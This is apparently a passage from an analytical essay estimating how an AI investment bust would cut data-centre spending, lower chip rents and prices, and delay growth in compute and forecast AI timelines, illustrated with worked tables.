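Neoclouds would probably fail first and Oracle next, since lenders are already wary of them. Among the labs, OpenAI is the most exposed because it spends about twice what it earns. Without new money, it would have to cut its costs by about half. Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its costs, and it has more than $100 billion from selling shares, but its commitments to suppliers would make its costs hard to cut.

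Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft could keep building from the profits of their older businesses, a cushion that *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) also points to. But they might choose to spend less. In 2024, before their budgets strained their finances, these three and Meta put 47 percent of their operating cash flow into capital expenditure. The same share of their latest operating cash flow, $664 billion, would be $312 billion a year, a little over half of the $594 billion they actually spent.

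Worldwide spending would fall further, because neoclouds, Oracle and the labs would cut more. If Chinese companies and their government spent another $100 billion, the worldwide total would be a little over $400 billion, more than 60 percent below Goldman's estimate of $1.1 trillion for 2026.

Existing chips would keep running. A one-gigawatt site currently earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year in rent and costs about $0.9 billion a year to run, so rents could fall by more than 90 percent before an owner saved money by switching it off. Bankruptcy would push rents down, because a new owner would have less money to recover. A buyer who paid $10 billion for a site that cost $38 billion would need $2.6 billion a year plus running costs to earn 10 percent a year over five years. The total is about $3.5 billion a year, roughly a third of today's rent.

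Lower rents would help labs that still had cash but hurt owners who had bought chips at full price and needed new loans. A lab with long contracts at old prices would benefit only if its suppliers renegotiated or failed.

New chips would become cheaper as well. Nvidia could halve its prices and still earn a gross margin of about 50 percent. If chips are half the cost of a cluster, the cluster would then cost a quarter less, and a 50 percent cut in spending would reduce the number of clusters bought by only a third.

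### A worked example

Suppose spending on AI equipment has been growing 70 percent a year and computing power per dollar 40 percent. Both the computing power bought each year and the total stock then grow 2.38-fold annually (1.7 × 1.4). Then spending halves, stays flat for a second year and returns to 70 percent annual growth, while chips keep improving at the same rate. In the table, spending in the last year before the bust is 100 and the stock at the end of that year is 1. Buyers install chips evenly through each year and retire none.

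| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 50 | 50 | 85 | 145 | 246 |
| Computing power bought | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 3.22 | 7.66 |
| Stock after the bust | 1 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 3.33 | 6.55 | 14.2 |
| Stock without a bust | 1 | 2.38 | 5.66 | 13.5 | 32.1 | 76.4 |

The stock grows tenfold in about 2.6 years without the bust and about 4.5 years with it, a delay of 1.9 years. Retiring chips after five years would add only about a month.

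In this example, the stock grows 41 percent even in the year when spending halves, because buyers are still adding many better chips to those they own. A two-year slump therefore delays the tenfold point by less than two years unless spending falls by more than about half.

| What happens to spending | Years until the stock is ten times larger | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| No bust | 2.6 | |
| Stays flat for two years, then regrows | 3.7 | 1.1 |
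| Falls 25%, stays there a second year, then regrows | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Falls 50%, stays there a second year, then regrows | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Falls 75%, stays there a second year, then regrows | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Falls 50%, regrows after one year | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| Falls 50%, stays there for three years, then regrows | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| Falls 50% and never regrows | 6.8 | 4.2 |

The last row resembles the telecom bust, in which spending fell by half and didn't regain its peak for two decades. In that row the stock still grows tenfold within seven years, because chip price-performance improves 40 percent a year. That rate may be optimistic for a long slump, since Nvidia and its suppliers pay for new designs and factories out of sales. Retiring old chips also matters more here and adds about half a year.

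A single lab's computing power also depends on its share of the world's stock. If a lab doubled its share during the central case, perhaps by renting capacity that failed neoclouds had built, the world's stock would need to grow only fivefold for the lab to have ten times its original computing power. That would take 3.5 years, a year longer than for a lab with a constant share and no bust. A lab that quadrupled its share, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, would take 2.4 years, slightly less than the constant-share lab with no bust. A lab that lost half its share would take 5.3 years.

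A bust still delays the winners. A lab that doubled its share without a bust would have reached the same point after 1.8 years, which is 1.7 years sooner. A bust can also change which lab is ahead. If OpenAI had to halve its costs while Google kept buying, Google would gain a lead it might not have won otherwise.

### Estimates of the effect on AI progress

The web tool that Whitfill and colleagues published with their study converts any yearly path of spending into a path for the time horizon. Their model ties the horizon to computing power, and with their ratio of 0.89, a tenfold increase in research computing lengthens the horizon about eightfold. The bust in the example delays computing power by 1.9 years, so that lengthening would also arrive almost two years late.

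The version of their formula that includes labor shows how much AI research workers could change this. The table gives the factor by which the horizon lengthens in one year, first with normal growth in the stock and then with the 41 percent growth of the bust's first year.

| | Research labor grows 1.6-fold | Research labor grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 2.38-fold | 1.9 | 3.3 |
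| Computing power grows 1.41-fold | 1.4 | 2.4 |

If AI multiplied research labor by ten each year, progress during the bust would be faster than normal progress with human researchers alone. Cotra infers roughly a tenfold increase for Anthropic in one year, but repeating it the next year would require a hundredfold increase in total. The figures are rough because the formula describes steady growth and assumes the labor needs no chips.

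Few forecasters have published an estimate of how far a crash, as opposed to a slowdown, would move their dates. In online discussions, some expect a financial crisis to have at most a modest effect on when dangerous AI arrives. They argue that share prices can fall without investment falling as much, particularly at companies whose other businesses hold up in a recession. Others think AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment, because money also determines how many people enter the field. In its original time-horizon paper, METR expected limits on computing power to slow progress "somewhat" and more work on algorithms to make up part of the loss. Epoch AI's date of 2035 for a lab with a trillion dollars of computing power is based on longer lead times and doesn't include a crash.

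The cause of the crash also matters to the forecast. If interest rates rose or a large lender failed, the missing money would be the main reason to expect later dates. If investors left because new models had stopped improving, that lack of progress would itself be evidence that the dates were too early, even if the money returned. The delays in the worked example cover only the missing money.

Some algorithmic ideas may also work well only in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab whose training runs stopped growing would miss such gains. He thinks the effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and their runs don't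 grow much in that time.

### A bust in 2027 and a bust in 2030

In AI 2027, coding is automated in March 2027 and AI systems are far beyond any person by December. The training runs behind those systems need chips that companies bought in 2026 or early 2027. A collapse in late 2027 would therefore come too late to change the scenario's dates much, while a collapse at the start of 2027 would come at close to the worst time for them.

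Dean's forecast of yearly chip output adds up to about 41 million H100e by the end of 2026 and 101 million by the end of 2027. If spending in 2027 fell to half of his 2026 figure, stayed there in 2028 and then grew 70 percent a year, the world would have roughly 59 million H100e at the end of 2027. It would reach 101 million around April 2029, about 16 months behind the story.

That delay applies to the whole industry, but OpenBrain could avoid it by taking a larger share of the chips. It would need about 34 percent of the smaller total, instead of 20 percent, to have as many chips as Dean projected. A company with plenty of cash might manage that while neoclouds were failing and rents were falling, but OpenAI, on which OpenBrain is based, would be unable to expand.

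A bust may soon come too late to change the dates in AI 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI researcher in 2027 that is so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler methods date the automated researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model dates it to as early as February 2027.

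METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change, so the report's uncertainty carries over to the new dates. Three months earlier, even the team member with the shortest timelines gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up the team now infers. If the new forecast is right, a collapse that began in 2028 would come after the event that matters most to the scenario. The collapse could still slow what follows, since new chip factories, power plants and robots need capital even when AI does the research.

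If the story is wrong about 2027, a bust in 2030 matters more. Several more years of growth would then be needed, and in Whitfill's model that is when slower spending causes the longest delays. But at the growth rates in the worked example, the world would have 13 times as much computing power at the start of 2030 as at the start of 2027, so labs could spend the slump running experiments on many more chips. Lenders would also have much more debt to write off, though, and might stay away longer.

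Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster is far more vulnerable to a bust in 2030 than to one that ends before then, because its builder would buy about two-thirds of the chips that year. If the builder had spent $240 billion in 2029 and could raise only $120 billion in 2030, it would buy about 14 million H100e instead of 68 million. The cluster would have 46 million H100e at the end of the year, less than half the planned 100 million. A bust would threaten Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 much less, since that forecast relies on a far smaller cluster.
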